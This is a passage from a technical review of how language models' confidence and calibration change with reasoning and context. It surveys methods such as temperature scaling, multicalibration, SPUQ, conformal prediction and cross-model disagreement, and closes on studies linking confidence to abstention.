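Some models contain a partial brake on this kind of confidence. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, worked out how entropy neurons, the units that seem to limit copying from the context, control the spread of the next-token probabilities. The mechanism has three steps:

1. The neuron adds a large vector to the hidden state in the network's last layer. The vector points in directions that have almost no effect on the logits. In GPT-2 Small, about a dozen of the 768 directions are like this.
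2. The network then normalises the hidden state, which means dividing it by a measure of its overall size. The added vector has made the state larger, so everything else in it shrinks.
3. The network computes the logits from what remains, so all the gaps between logits shrink by the same factor.

The effect is the same as raising the temperature, so the ranking of the tokens by probability doesn't change. For example, doubling the size of the hidden state has the same effect as doubling the temperature.

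Stolfo and colleagues tested what entropy neurons do when text repeats by showing GPT-2 Small 100 passages from web pages, each 100 tokens long and shown twice in a row. During the second copy, the model became far more certain and one entropy neuron became much more active. When the researchers stopped that neuron from rising above its average level in the first copy, the entropy of the predictions fell by up to 70%, which showed that the neuron had been holding confidence down. The neuron responded to induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier copy of the current text and predict that it will continue the same way. Disabling three of these heads brought the neuron's activity close to its level during the first copy.

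This hedging hurts predictions slightly when the model is right and helps much more when it is confidently wrong. The effect is weak, though, since confidence in the second copy was high even with the neuron working, and two of the other entropy neurons seemed to raise confidence slightly. Stolfo and colleagues also found entropy neurons in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B, but they ran the detailed test with repeated text only on GPT-2 Small.

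### Evidence that reasoning improves stated confidence

Podolak and Verma found in a single model that reasoning can make stated confidence more informative. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* tests this more widely, comparing six models trained to reason at length with the ordinary versions of the same four 32-billion-parameter models. Both kinds of model had to think step by step and then choose one of ten confidence levels, from "Almost no chance" to "Almost certain".

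The reasoning models had better ECE, Brier scores and AUROC in 33 of 36 combinations of model and question set. The published results for two of the six, QwQ and Qwen3 in its thinking mode, are identical in every column, which suggests a copying error, so the true count may differ. Higher accuracy doesn't explain the advantage. On one set of factual questions, GLM-Z1 was right 57% of the time and its ordinary counterpart 64%, yet GLM-Z1 had the lower ECE (0.21 against 0.25) and the higher AUROC (0.72 against 0.64).

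To find out which part of the reasoning helps, the researchers took R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's reasoning on TriviaQA, had GPT-4.1 edit it or cut it short, then asked the Qwen model for its answer and confidence again.

| Reasoning in the context | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 73% | 0.042 | 0.78 |
| Without the final assessment of confidence | 72% | 0.063 | 0.76 |
| Without phrases such as "maybe" | 73% | 0.109 | 0.84 |
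| Without alternatives and backtracking | 73% | 0.161 | 0.73 |
| None | 70% | 0.150 | 0.69 |

Removing the alternatives hurt calibration the most. The edited text kept only the steps that supported the final answer, like the line about Rome in the first example, and the model was about as badly calibrated with it as with no reasoning at all. The edit also shortened the reasoning, but length alone doesn't seem to explain the damage. When the researchers made models think longer by adding "Wait" at the end, calibration did not reliably improve.

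Ordinary models benefited too. After seeing three examples of this exploratory style, GLM-4 lowered its ECE on TriviaQA from 0.150 to 0.029.

### Evidence that more reasoning causes overconfidence

In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether reasoning models become better calibrated when they reason more. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini answer questions at low, medium and high reasoning effort and state their confidence from 0 to 100. On GPQA, which consists of graduate-level science questions, high effort raised accuracy by 10.8% and lowered ECE by 5.5%. On the short factual questions of SimpleQA, accuracy rose only a little and ECE rose by more. Thinking longer doesn't help a model work out an obscure date it never learned, as it can with a physics problem.

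Mei and colleagues then looked only at questions that a model got wrong at every level of effort. Accuracy on these questions is zero, so the ECE equals the average confidence. It rose by 7 percentage points in o3-mini and by 2 in Claude, so the extra thinking made both models more confident in wrong answers. Confidence in right answers may also have risen, and this test can't show which rose more.

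When a fresh copy of the model had to find flaws in the reasoning before rating the answer, calibration improved in o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 but got worse in Claude.

Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, reach the most negative conclusion, but they measured how well models identify experts' confidence in a statement. They took 300 statements from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, removed the experts' labels ("low", "medium", "high" or "very high" confidence), and asked models to restore them. A model that overestimates the experts' confidence isn't necessarily overconfident in its own answer.

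Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy at this task was 41.7% without thinking and peaked at 45.0% with a thinking budget of 64 to 192 tokens. It fell to 35.7% at 768 tokens and returned to 41.7% at the maximum of 24,576. As the budget grew from 0 to 384 tokens, the model's overestimate of the experts' confidence rose from 6% to 21%. The experiment varied the budget only for this model.

*Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (2025), however, reports that longer reasoning made models more cautious and better calibrated on tasks with several correct solutions.

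### Why the results disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from how the studies measure confidence. Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, compared several measures on the same questions, using models that take both images and text. They scored each measure by its prediction rejection ratio, which shows how well it ranks right answers above wrong ones, from 0 for a random ranking to 1 for a perfect one. These are the results for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL on MathVista, a set of maths questions about images.

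| Measure | No reasoning | Reasoning on request | Version trained to reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence likelihood | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| P(True), as a yes-or-no question | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.29 |
| Self-consistency | 0.35 | 0.68 | 0.77 |

Accuracy rose from 64% to 70% when the model was asked to reason, and to 80% in the version trained to reason. Sequence likelihood became useless as a measure of confidence, but self-consistency became twice as good. A researcher who recorded only one of these measures could have concluded either that reasoning ruins confidence estimates or that it greatly improves them. On naming pet breeds, where reasoning slightly lowered accuracy, every confidence measure got worse, including self-consistency.

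Welch and colleagues explain the fall in sequence likelihood with the mechanism from the Rome example. By the time the model writes its final answer, the reasoning has already stated it. To test this, they took 3,900 questions where the reasoning contained the answer, hid every mention of the answer there, and recomputed the probability of the same final answer.

| Context | Prediction rejection ratio of sequence likelihood |
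|---|---|
| No reasoning | 0.50 |
| Full reasoning | 0.14 |
| Reasoning with the answer hidden | 0.48 |
| Reasoning with as many random tokens hidden | 0.21 |

Hiding the answer restored nearly all of the lost ranking. The answers after reasoning were the same in the last three rows, so a change in accuracy can't explain it. Longer reasoning went with lower confidence, which also counts against length as the cause.

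*Multiple Choice Questions* (2025) reports that text-only models become more confident when they reason before choosing an option, and that the increase is larger when they are wrong. A similar effect may explain these results, but wrong answers also tend to start with lower confidence, which leaves more room for an increase.

The choice of confidence measure can't fully explain the different results, because Mei and colleagues and *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* both used stated confidence. But one compared exploratory reasoning with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, while the other compared more reasoning with less. It may well be that weighing alternatives helps and that reasoning for longer adds little, except where it leads to more correct answers. The task therefore matters, as the contrast between GPQA and SimpleQA shows. The model matters too, since o3-mini's confidence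 in its wrong answers rose much more than Claude's.

These findings don't establish how reasoning and context length affect confidence in the leading models of late 2026. Developers' reports are little help because, according to *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026), GPT-4's was the last major one to include calibration figures.

### When surrounding text cuts reasoning short

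If considering alternatives improves a model's confidence, skipping them could make it worse. *Reasoning Shift* shows that irrelevant text can make models skip them. The researchers gave five reasoning models 400 olympiad-level maths problems, either alone or after 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare's plays marked as "old data".

| Model | Accuracy, alone → after Shakespeare | Reasoning tokens, alone → after Shakespeare |
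|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5% → 67.8% | 28,771 → 16,415 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7% → 67.0% | 9,240 → 6,252 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8% → 64.0% | 24,180 → 11,876 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 82.8% → 80.3% | 23,090 → 19,879 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8% → 70.8% | 29,615 → 23,380 |

Other additions also shortened the reasoning. The largest drop, 74%, was for Gemini on science questions when an unrelated problem and its answer appeared earlier in the conversation.

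The models still identified the task correctly. When Qwen3-32B mentioned the plays at all, it dismissed them in a sentence. On easier maths problems, it reached its first candidate answer slightly sooner with the plays in the context (698 tokens) than without them (797 tokens). Most of the reduction in reasoning length came after that answer, in the part where the model would normally check its work, which was 36% shorter with the plays.

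The researchers then kept the reasoning fixed and changed only what came before it. They took reasoning that Qwen3-32B had written with added text in its context, removed the last 64 tokens, and let the model continue. The model finished within the next 64 tokens in 21% of cases when only the problem came before the reasoning, and in 46% when 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare were added in front. With the Shakespeare, words like "wait" and "alternatively" were also much rarer.

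They measured confidence in a similar way, by interrupting the reasoning and having the model choose one of ten phrases. The table shows how often Qwen3-32B chose the highest, "Almost certain", for reasoning it had originally written without any added text.

| Text before the problem | Nearly complete reasoning | First half of the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 38% |
| 128 tokens of Shakespeare | 68% | 50% |
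| 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare | 90% | 58% |
| An unrelated exchange | 78% | 49% |

Shakespeare is no evidence about a maths problem, so nothing justified the higher ratings. But they may not have made calibration worse. The problems were fairly easy (the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 solved about 95% of them), and the researchers didn't compare confidence with accuracy. When they asked for a number instead of a phrase, the share of top ratings for nearly complete reasoning rose only from 86% to 90%.

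Shorter reasoning explains only part of the lost accuracy. The researchers trained a version of Olmo 3 on problems with irrelevant text added, after which its reasoning stayed almost as long with 32,000 extra tokens as without them. Its accuracy still fell from 96.1% to 93.8%, compared with a fall from 94.5% to 91.4% before this training. In another test, they added "Wait, let's check everything again" to reasoning that Gemma 4 had written after the plays. Accuracy reached 68.3% when they left the plays in the context and 71.8% when they removed them.

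### How length can weaken attention

One reason to expect trouble in long contexts lies in the arithmetic of attention. An attention head gives every earlier token a score and turns the scores into weights with a softmax, so the weights always add up to 1. Suppose one key token scores s and each of n other tokens scores 0. The weight on the key token is

weight = eˢ / (eˢ + n)

With s = 8, the key token gets a weight of 0.75 among 1,000 other tokens, 0.23 among 10,000 and 0.03 among 100,000. The token's score would have to rise by ln(100), or 4.6, to keep its weight at 0.75 when the context becomes a hundred times longer.

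Weaker attention can flatten the output probabilities. Suppose the attention weight on the true latitudes falls from 0.75 to 0.23, and their effect on the logit gap between Rome and New York shrinks in proportion. The latitudes then raise Rome's probability from 0.73 to 0.83 instead of 0.95. This example is simplified, because a real network has many heads and can learn to give key tokens higher scores.

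Dilution of attention also predicts lower confidence, but Qwen3-32B's stated confidence went up when the context grew, so dilution can't be the whole explanation. *Reasoning Shift* does not establish the internal cause.

### Separating length, distraction and position

Adding text makes the context longer, but it can also distract the model and move the relevant passage, so a matched comparison has to change only one of length, distraction and position at a time.

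| Cause to test | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Length | The amount of neutral filler | The key passage and its distance from the question |
| Distraction | The content of the filler | The number of tokens and the place of the key passage |
| Position | The place of the key passage | All the text |

Longer contexts seem to reduce accuracy even without distraction. *Reasoning Shift* cites a 2025 experiment by Yufeng Du and colleagues in which models performed worse in long contexts even though they could attend only to the relevant tokens. The paper's own results also support this. Replacing Shakespeare with mathematical lemmas and proofs, which look far more relevant to an olympiad problem, changed neither accuracy nor the length of the reasoning by much. Reasoning also became shorter as more text was added. A few hundred tokens cut Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning by 18%, and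 longer additions cut it by about half.

The comparison of 128 with 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare is the closest thing to a test of how context length affects confidence, but it covers only one model and one set of problems. The problem always came last, so the comparison doesn't test the effect of its position. Irrelevant search results and extra conversation turns have mixed effects on confidence, but these effects can't be attributed to length alone, because both also add content.

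Models often miss information in the middle of a long context that they would find at the beginning or end, an effect called "lost in the middle". *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* argues that this harms calibration, because a model's stated confidence stays high while its access to earlier text gets worse. The effect itself, however, concerns retrieval rather than confidence. Testing the argument would require moving one decisive passage through a long document and checking whether confidence falls where accuracy does.

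## Correcting confidence across different contexts

Developers fit a correction for a model's confidence using the prompts they have, but users send different ones. A correction that works in one context can therefore leave the model overconfident or underconfident in another.

### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides all of a model's logits by one number, T, before the softmax. This doesn't affect accuracy, because the logits stay in the same order. A developer picks the T that makes the right answers most probable on a set of labelled examples, then uses it for new questions. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) compared temperature scaling with other corrections and found it the simplest and often the most effective.

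When the logits of two options differ by 4, confidence in the favoured one is 1 / (1 + e^(−4/T)):

| T | Confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.73 |

Suppose a model has this gap on every question, and is right 88% of the time without documents (closed-book questions) and 73% of the time with misleading ones. Its confidence matches its accuracy at a T of 2 on closed-book questions and a T of 4 with misleading documents. If both kinds of question are equally common, the best single T is about 2.8. This gives a confidence of about 81% on every question, which is about 7.5 points too low on closed-book questions and 7.5 points too high with misleading documents.

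Temperature scaling also can't correct the confidence of a model that is usually wrong. Raising T moves the probabilities of the two answers towards 0.5 but never past it, so if misleading documents left the model right only 30% of the time, its confidence in the answer it gives would still be above 50% at any temperature. Contextual calibration, by contrast, can change which answer has the higher probability.

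According to *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026), a temperature learned on one dataset generalises poorly to others, so each dataset needs its own. The paper proposes learning temperatures together with the model's weights during training. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) instead fits separate temperatures for each model and dataset, including closed-book trivia and questions about a supplied passage, and defends this as a normal part of adapting a model to a new task. This is reasonable for a product that does one task, but less suited to a general chatbot, which receives all kinds of prompts.

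### Calibration within groups of contexts

Multicalibration allows different corrections for different groups of prompts. Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024), in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, describe a model that is overconfident about academic citations and underconfident about US state capitals, yet perfectly calibrated overall. Their basic algorithm works like this:

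1. Collect answers marked right or wrong, each with a starting confidence such as P(True).
2. Assign the answers to groups, which may overlap. A question can belong to both "mathematics" and "needs high-school knowledge".
3. Find the group and confidence level with the worst error, taking into account both the gap between confidence and accuracy and the number of answers affected.
4. Shift the confidence of those answers by the gap. If mathematics answers with a confidence of 0.8 are right 60% of the time, they get 0.6.
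5. Repeat until no large error remains.

The corrections must be repeated because correcting one group can disturb another that overlaps with it. Each round lowers the Brier score on the labelled data, so the process has to end. But some combinations of group and confidence level contain only a few answers, and a correction based on them may not hold for new questions. An improved version therefore corrects larger sets, such as all mathematics answers with a confidence of at least 0.8, and stops when results on a separate set of questions stop improving.

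Detommaso and colleagues formed the groups by clustering similar prompts or by asking a language model yes-or-no questions about them. They tested four models, the largest with 13 billion parameters, on six question sets. On MMLU, the improved version lowered the average Brier score from 0.305 to 0.225. Adjusting the logits with the same two numbers for every question, a method closely related to temperature scaling, lowered it almost as much, to 0.228.

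The groups made more difference to calibration within subjects. Multicalibration beat the simple adjustment in all 16 MMLU subject areas, though usually only slightly. On law questions, the typical gap between confidence and accuracy was about 36 points before correction, 10 after the simple adjustment and 9 after multicalibration. On security questions, the figures were 39, 19 and 15.

To handle changes of context, a developer would need labelled answers for each of several groups of prompts, such as "no documents", "documents that disagree" and "the user has objected". MTCal, which sets separate targets for each turn of a conversation, is a simple case. The software must also recognise which group a new prompt belongs to. Counting turns is easy, but identifying false documents is harder, and software that could do so could remove them instead of correcting for their effect on confidence.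 Detommaso and colleagues add that their guarantee covers only prompts like those in the labelled data, not prompts designed to mislead the model.

### When the kind of context is unknown

Suppose 10% of prompts contain misleading documents, and the model answers 73% of these and 88% of the rest correctly. If the software that corrects the model's confidence can't tell the two kinds of prompt apart, the best it can do on average is give every answer a confidence of 87%. That is about 14 percentage points too high for the prompts with misleading documents.

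A classifier that estimates what kind of context a prompt contains would help. If it gives a prompt a 60% chance of containing misleading documents, confidence should be 0.6 × 0.73 + 0.4 × 0.88 = 0.79. This works only if the classifier's probabilities can be trusted. One of the guarantees in *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) similarly requires a multicalibrated classifier.

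The cautious alternative is to use 0.73 for every prompt. The system would then not be overconfident in either kind of context, but it would be underconfident by 15 points most of the time.

### Averaging over changed prompts

Sampling with perturbation for uncertainty quantification (SPUQ) measures whether an answer stays the same when the prompt changes slightly. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SPUQ*, reword the question, add meaningless tokens such as extra question marks, or replace the system message with a similar one. They can also change the sampling temperature. The model answers the original prompt and each variant, and its confidence in the original answer y₀ is

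c = Σᵢ wᵢ s(y₀, yᵢ) / Σᵢ wᵢ

Here, s measures how similar the answer to variant i is to the original answer. The weight wᵢ measures how similar the variant is to the original prompt, so a bad paraphrase counts for less.

In one example, GPT-3 answered "No" with a probability of 92% when asked "Will Jay-Z reach the age of 60 before Kendrick Lamar?" The answer is wrong because Jay-Z is older. GPT-3 answered "Yes" to two of four paraphrases and "No" to the other two, each with a probability of at least 83%, so SPUQ gave the original answer a confidence of 0.50. Repeating the original question would mostly have produced the same wrong answer.

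Across GPT-3, ChatGPT, GPT-4 and two PaLM 2 models, SPUQ cut the expected calibration error (ECE) by about half on average compared with existing methods. Most of the gain came from the first five variants. Gao and colleagues chose the type of variant and the similarity measure using only 30 labelled examples. But raising the sampling temperature also lowered ECE, so some of the gain may come from making all answers more varied, including correct ones.

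The tests changed the wording of the question and a few short system messages, such as "You are a friendly assistant". If the prompt contains a false document, rewording the question leaves it there, and the model may copy the same error every time. Detecting reliance on one document would require variants that each omit a different document.

### Separating ambiguity from missing knowledge

A model can give different answers because it lacks knowledge or because the question has several meanings. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, separate these causes by having a language model write several clarifications of the question. For "Who is the president of this country?", one clarification might specify the US and another France. The model answers each clarified question several times, and the uncertainty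 of the combined answers splits into two parts:

H(Y | X) = I(Y; C | X) + E_C[H(Y | X, C)]

H is entropy, X the question, Y the answer and C the clarification. The first term on the right measures how much the answers depend on the clarification, which indicates ambiguity. The second is the average uncertainty that remains after clarification, which indicates missing knowledge.

Suppose two clarifications are equally likely. In the first case below, the model is certain of a different name for each country. In the second, it is split evenly between the same two names whichever clarification it gets.

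| | Total entropy | Ambiguity | Missing knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain, but of different names | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Undecided between the same names | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |

Although the total is the same in both cases, the system should ask which country the user means in the first and look up the answer in the second.

Hou and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on 200 questions from AmbigQA, some of them ambiguous. The ambiguity term distinguished ambiguous from clear questions with an AUROC of 0.72 when GPT-4 wrote the clarifications, compared with 0.55 for semantic entropy. With the dataset's own clarifications, it reached 0.90, so finding the possible meanings was the main difficulty. The total entropy also predicted wrong answers, with an AUROC of 0.72 on Natural Questions, compared with 0.64 for semantic entropy, and 0.90 on maths problems from GSM8K, compared with 0.88.

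Disagreement between prompts has a different meaning in SPUQ, because a paraphrase should keep the meaning of the question while a clarification should narrow it. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) describes changes to the prompt as a way to learn about epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge. Neither method is likely to reveal a false document that leads the model to the same answer each time, because both terms in the formula would be close to zero.

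### Training with a scoring rule

Reasoning models usually learn through reinforcement learning, in which the model tries to answer and training makes well-rewarded behaviour more likely. The standard reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as knowledge. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state a confidence q as well and subtract its Brier score:

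reward = y − (q − y)²

Here y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The table gives the rewards for an answer that has a 70% chance of being right.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.40 |
| 0.7 | 0.91 | −0.49 | 0.49 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.45 |

The model earns the highest average reward by stating its honest confidence. For an answer with a probability p of being right, that reward is p², so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. If the reward were only the negative Brier score, a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 would earn 0, more than the average of −0.21 for an answer with an honest confidence of 70%. Replacing the Brier score with log loss would also create this problem, even if the reward for correctness were kept. An answer with an honest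 confidence of 50% would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 would still earn 0.

NOVA's training keeps only the best-scoring response to each question, but Damani and colleagues' reward counts the unlucky attempts too.

Qwen2.5-7B was trained on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs. A third of the questions came with both relevant paragraphs, a third with one and a third with neither, so the model had to learn to respond to missing evidence. The table also shows averages over six other question sets covering trivia, maths, science and common sense.

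| Training | HotpotQA, accuracy | HotpotQA, ECE | Other sets, accuracy | Other sets, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward for correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The new reward greatly improved calibration with almost no loss of accuracy. It also had an advantage on the other sets, but an ECE of 0.21 is still high, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to several incompatible answers. A separate classifier, a second copy of the base model trained to judge the answers, came fairly close in calibration, with an ECE of 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.24 on the other sets. But its AUROC on the other sets was only 0.58, compared with 0.68 for the model trained with the new reward.

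The model also learned to write an analysis of its uncertainty before stating its confidence. Leaving out the analysis raised ECE to 0.09 on HotpotQA and 0.26 elsewhere. Prompting the model trained only for correctness to write the same analysis lowered its HotpotQA ECE slightly, from 0.37 to 0.34, so the reward mattered more than the prompt.

The HotpotQA figure is a single average, so it doesn't show whether calibration was equally good with two, one or no relevant paragraphs. The training also removed evidence but didn't add false evidence. A model that has learned to lower its confidence when a paragraph is missing won't necessarily do so when a paragraph is wrong.

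### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction gives a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. A common version for multiple-choice questions has three steps:

1. Ask the model questions with known answers, and give each a score of 1 minus the probability of the right answer.
2. Sort the scores. With 99 questions and a target of 90%, the threshold is the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 0.80.
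3. For a new question, keep every option with a score of at most 0.80, which means a probability of at least 0.20.

The guarantee is

P(the right answer is in the set) ≥ 1 − α

where α is the permitted error rate, here 0.1. It holds for any model, even a badly calibrated one, because a poor model just produces larger sets. It is an average over questions, however, and promises nothing about a particular question or kind of context. It also requires the old and new questions to be exchangeable, meaning that the new question could just as well have been any of the 99. In an early test with LLaMA-13B, *Conformal Prediction with Large Language Models for Multi-Choice Question Answering* (2023) reports that the sets reached the 90% target in every subject.

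Changing the context can break exchangeability even when the questions stay the same. In the example of Rome and New York, the model gives Rome 0.73 and New York 0.27 after the bare question, so the prediction set contains both cities. After the paragraph of invented latitudes, it gives Rome 0.05 and New York 0.95, so the set contains only New York. The smaller set suggests greater certainty, but it excludes Rome, the right answer.

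Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, measured this effect in Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. They set the threshold for including an answer in the prediction set using questions the models answered alone, then showed the models messages in which other participants all gave the same answer. The share of prediction sets containing the correct answer fell from 90% to 74% when the other participants were wrong, and rose to about 94% when they were right.

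Some methods restore the guarantee when the mix of questions changes. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives more weight to labelled questions that resemble the new ones, and estimates the weights from unlabelled prompts in the new domain. On MMLU, this gave more reliable coverage than the standard method. But Hu and Su used the same questions in both conditions, and only the model's probabilities changed. If none of the labelled questions includes misleading messages, reweighting them cannot show how the model scores answers after reading such messages.

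Retrieved documents cause similar problems. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, studied a version that splits an answer into separate claims and deletes those with low scores, so that all the remaining claims should be true with a chosen probability. Using open-weight models from the Qwen3, Llama 3, SmolLM2 and gpt-oss families, they found that the guarantee failed when there was distracting material or when the new data differed from the calibration data. At strict settings, the filter often deleted so much that the answer was useless, though even an empty answer counts as true.

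Even changes outside the text can affect coverage. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) varied only the temperature and the precision of the numbers stored in the network. They tested eight small models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Coverage in one low-temperature setting was 90% when the threshold came from that setting, but averaged 64% when it came from one of the others.

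Their cautious solution is to compute a threshold for each setting and always use the largest. This keeps the guarantee in every setting the developer has prepared for, even if the current one is unknown. A developer could do the same for contexts. If prompts with misleading documents required a threshold of 0.96, the system would keep every option with a probability of at least 0.04, and Rome would stay in the set. However, the lists of answers would be longer when the documents are good, and the guarantee would not cover a kind of context missing from the labelled data.

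### Disagreement between models

Self-consistency fails when a model repeats the same wrong answer. At the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a team led from MIT presented a method for finding such cases by comparing several models. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, compute three quantities from the similarity in meaning between answers:

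- aleatoric uncertainty (AU) = 1 − the average similarity among the model's own answers;
- total uncertainty (TU) = 1 − the average similarity between its answers and those of a group of models;
- epistemic uncertainty (EU) = TU − AU.

EU is high when a model's answers are consistent with each other but differ from the group's. For example, if its answers have an average similarity of 0.95 to each other but only 0.40 to the group's, AU is 0.05, TU is 0.60 and EU is 0.55.

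The main test used ten tasks and five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters from different developers. It took two answers from each model instead of ten from one, so the number of samples stayed the same. Average AUROC was higher with TU than with AU on every task, by as much as 0.15 on HotpotQA. Among the 5% of answers with the lowest AU, wrong answers had significantly higher EU than right ones, so the method finds some confident errors. On SimpleQA, AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o but only from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The method works best when a question has one correct answer. Two good summaries of an article can differ greatly, and the method would count that difference as uncertainty.

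Hamidieh and colleagues warn that models with similar training data or biases may agree on a wrong answer, which hides the uncertainty. A shared context could have the same effect. If all five models are given the false date of 27 February for the close of the 2022 Winter Olympics and repeat it, their answers will be nearly identical and TU will be close to zero.

Hu and Su's results support this concern. Their four models were also in Hamidieh and colleagues' group of five. When Hu and Su averaged the four models' probabilities and showed all of them the same wrong messages, coverage fell from 90% to 76%. Among the questions that the sets had covered despite low confidence, coverage fell from 87% to 47%, a larger drop than in three of the four models separately. Pooling didn't cancel the errors because the same text pushed every model in the same direction. Hu and Su tested averaged probabilities,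 so their results don't directly measure how far TU would fall.

One possible remedy is to give the main model the document and the other models only the question. Disagreement would show that the answer depends on the document. This method would also flag correct answers about recent events that the other models never learned about, so someone would still have to judge whether the document is reliable.

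### Access, cost and transfer

| Method | Access | Cost | Evidence from other contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | Logits | Labelled examples for each kind of task | Poor transfer between datasets |
| Multicalibration | Any confidence score | Labelled examples in every group | Guarantee limited to prompts like the labelled ones |
| SPUQ | Text | About five extra answers, plus the paraphrases | Works across rewordings; false documents untested |
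| Clarification | Text | Several clarified questions, each answered repeatedly | Works on ambiguous questions and instructions |
| Training with a scoring rule | Model weights | A training run and longer answers | ECE of 0.03 on HotpotQA, 0.21 on other sets |
| Disagreement between models | Text from several models | About ten answers in total | Works across ten tasks; a shared false document untested |
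| Conformal prediction | A score for each option or claim | Labelled examples, little extra per answer | Coverage falls from 90% to 74% after misleading messages |

Someone who can see only a commercial model's text output can use SPUQ, clarification or disagreement between models, or can present the model's answer to it as the user's, which takes only one more request. A company that trains its own model can build calibration into the reward and avoid drawing extra samples for every question. It could also include false documents and mistaken users in the training without changing the reward. The model would then have to learn when such text makes its answers less reliable.

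## Effects on abstention, agents and human trust

Suppose a company's chatbot shows an answer only if its confidence is at least 0.8, and otherwise says "I don't know". The company tests this threshold on 1,000 questions, then asks the same questions again after adding a search step that supplies documents.

| | Without documents | With documents |
|---|---|---|
| Answers above the threshold | 600 | 800 |
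| Accuracy of those answers | 90% | 75% |
| Right answers shown | 540 | 600 |
| Wrong answers shown | 60 | 200 |

At the same threshold, users now see 140 more wrong answers and 60 more right ones. The change is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does less than 43% as much harm as a right answer does good.

The company can't detect the problem by counting the answers that pass the threshold. Better documents could also have raised that number from 600 to 800, but with 95% accuracy and only 40 errors. To tell the two cases apart, the company has to mark answers as right or wrong in the new context.

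If right answers still tend to receive higher confidence than wrong ones, the company can raise the threshold for questions with documents until accuracy recovers. That may not work when documents contradict each other. In Liu and colleagues' tests, contradictory passages lowered the AUROC to about 0.5, where a higher threshold removes right and wrong answers at about the same rate. With a fixed threshold, unhelpful documents can also make a model refuse questions it could answer.

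### Confidence as a cause of behaviour

Models can also decline to answer without any outside software comparing their confidence with a threshold. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran and colleagues tested whether confidence controls that decision. They turned 1,000 factual questions from SimpleQA into multiple-choice questions with four options, and ran the experiment in four phases:

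1. The model had to answer, and the researchers recorded its confidence.
2. The model got the same questions with a fifth option, which was to decline.
3. The researchers altered the model's hidden states to raise or lower its confidence.
4. The prompt told the model to decline if its confidence was below a stated threshold.

In the second phase, GPT-4o declined 57% of the questions. Its confidence from the first phase was the best predictor of which questions it declined, with an effect about ten times as large as that of difficulty, subject matter or the availability of relevant text on Wikipedia. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or decline at 77% confidence, and an increase of 10 percentage points in confidence made it about 12 points less likely to decline.

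Declining to answer didn't make GPT-4o much more accurate. Compared with the first phase, it avoided 229 wrong answers but gave up 337 right ones. The prompt may have made the model too cautious by warning that some questions might have no correct option, when all of them had one.

In the third phase, the researchers took 50 questions that Gemma 3 27B had answered correctly, 25 with high confidence and 25 with low confidence. They calculated the difference between the two groups' average hidden states, then added it to or subtracted it from the model's hidden states on 500 other questions. Gemma declined to answer 28% of these when its hidden states were unchanged, 66.5% after the strongest shift towards low confidence and 7.0% after the strongest shift towards high confidence.

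Kumaran and colleagues attribute 67% of this effect to a shift of confidence away from declining and towards the real answers, and 26% to a change in how the model turns confidence into a decision. The 67% figure is partly built into the method, because the measure of the shift includes the probability of declining and Gemma always picked the most probable option. The measure is therefore close to the behaviour it is meant to explain. The experiment shows that an internal signal controls whether Gemma declines, but it is weaker evidence that this signal estimates how likely Gemma's answer is to be right.

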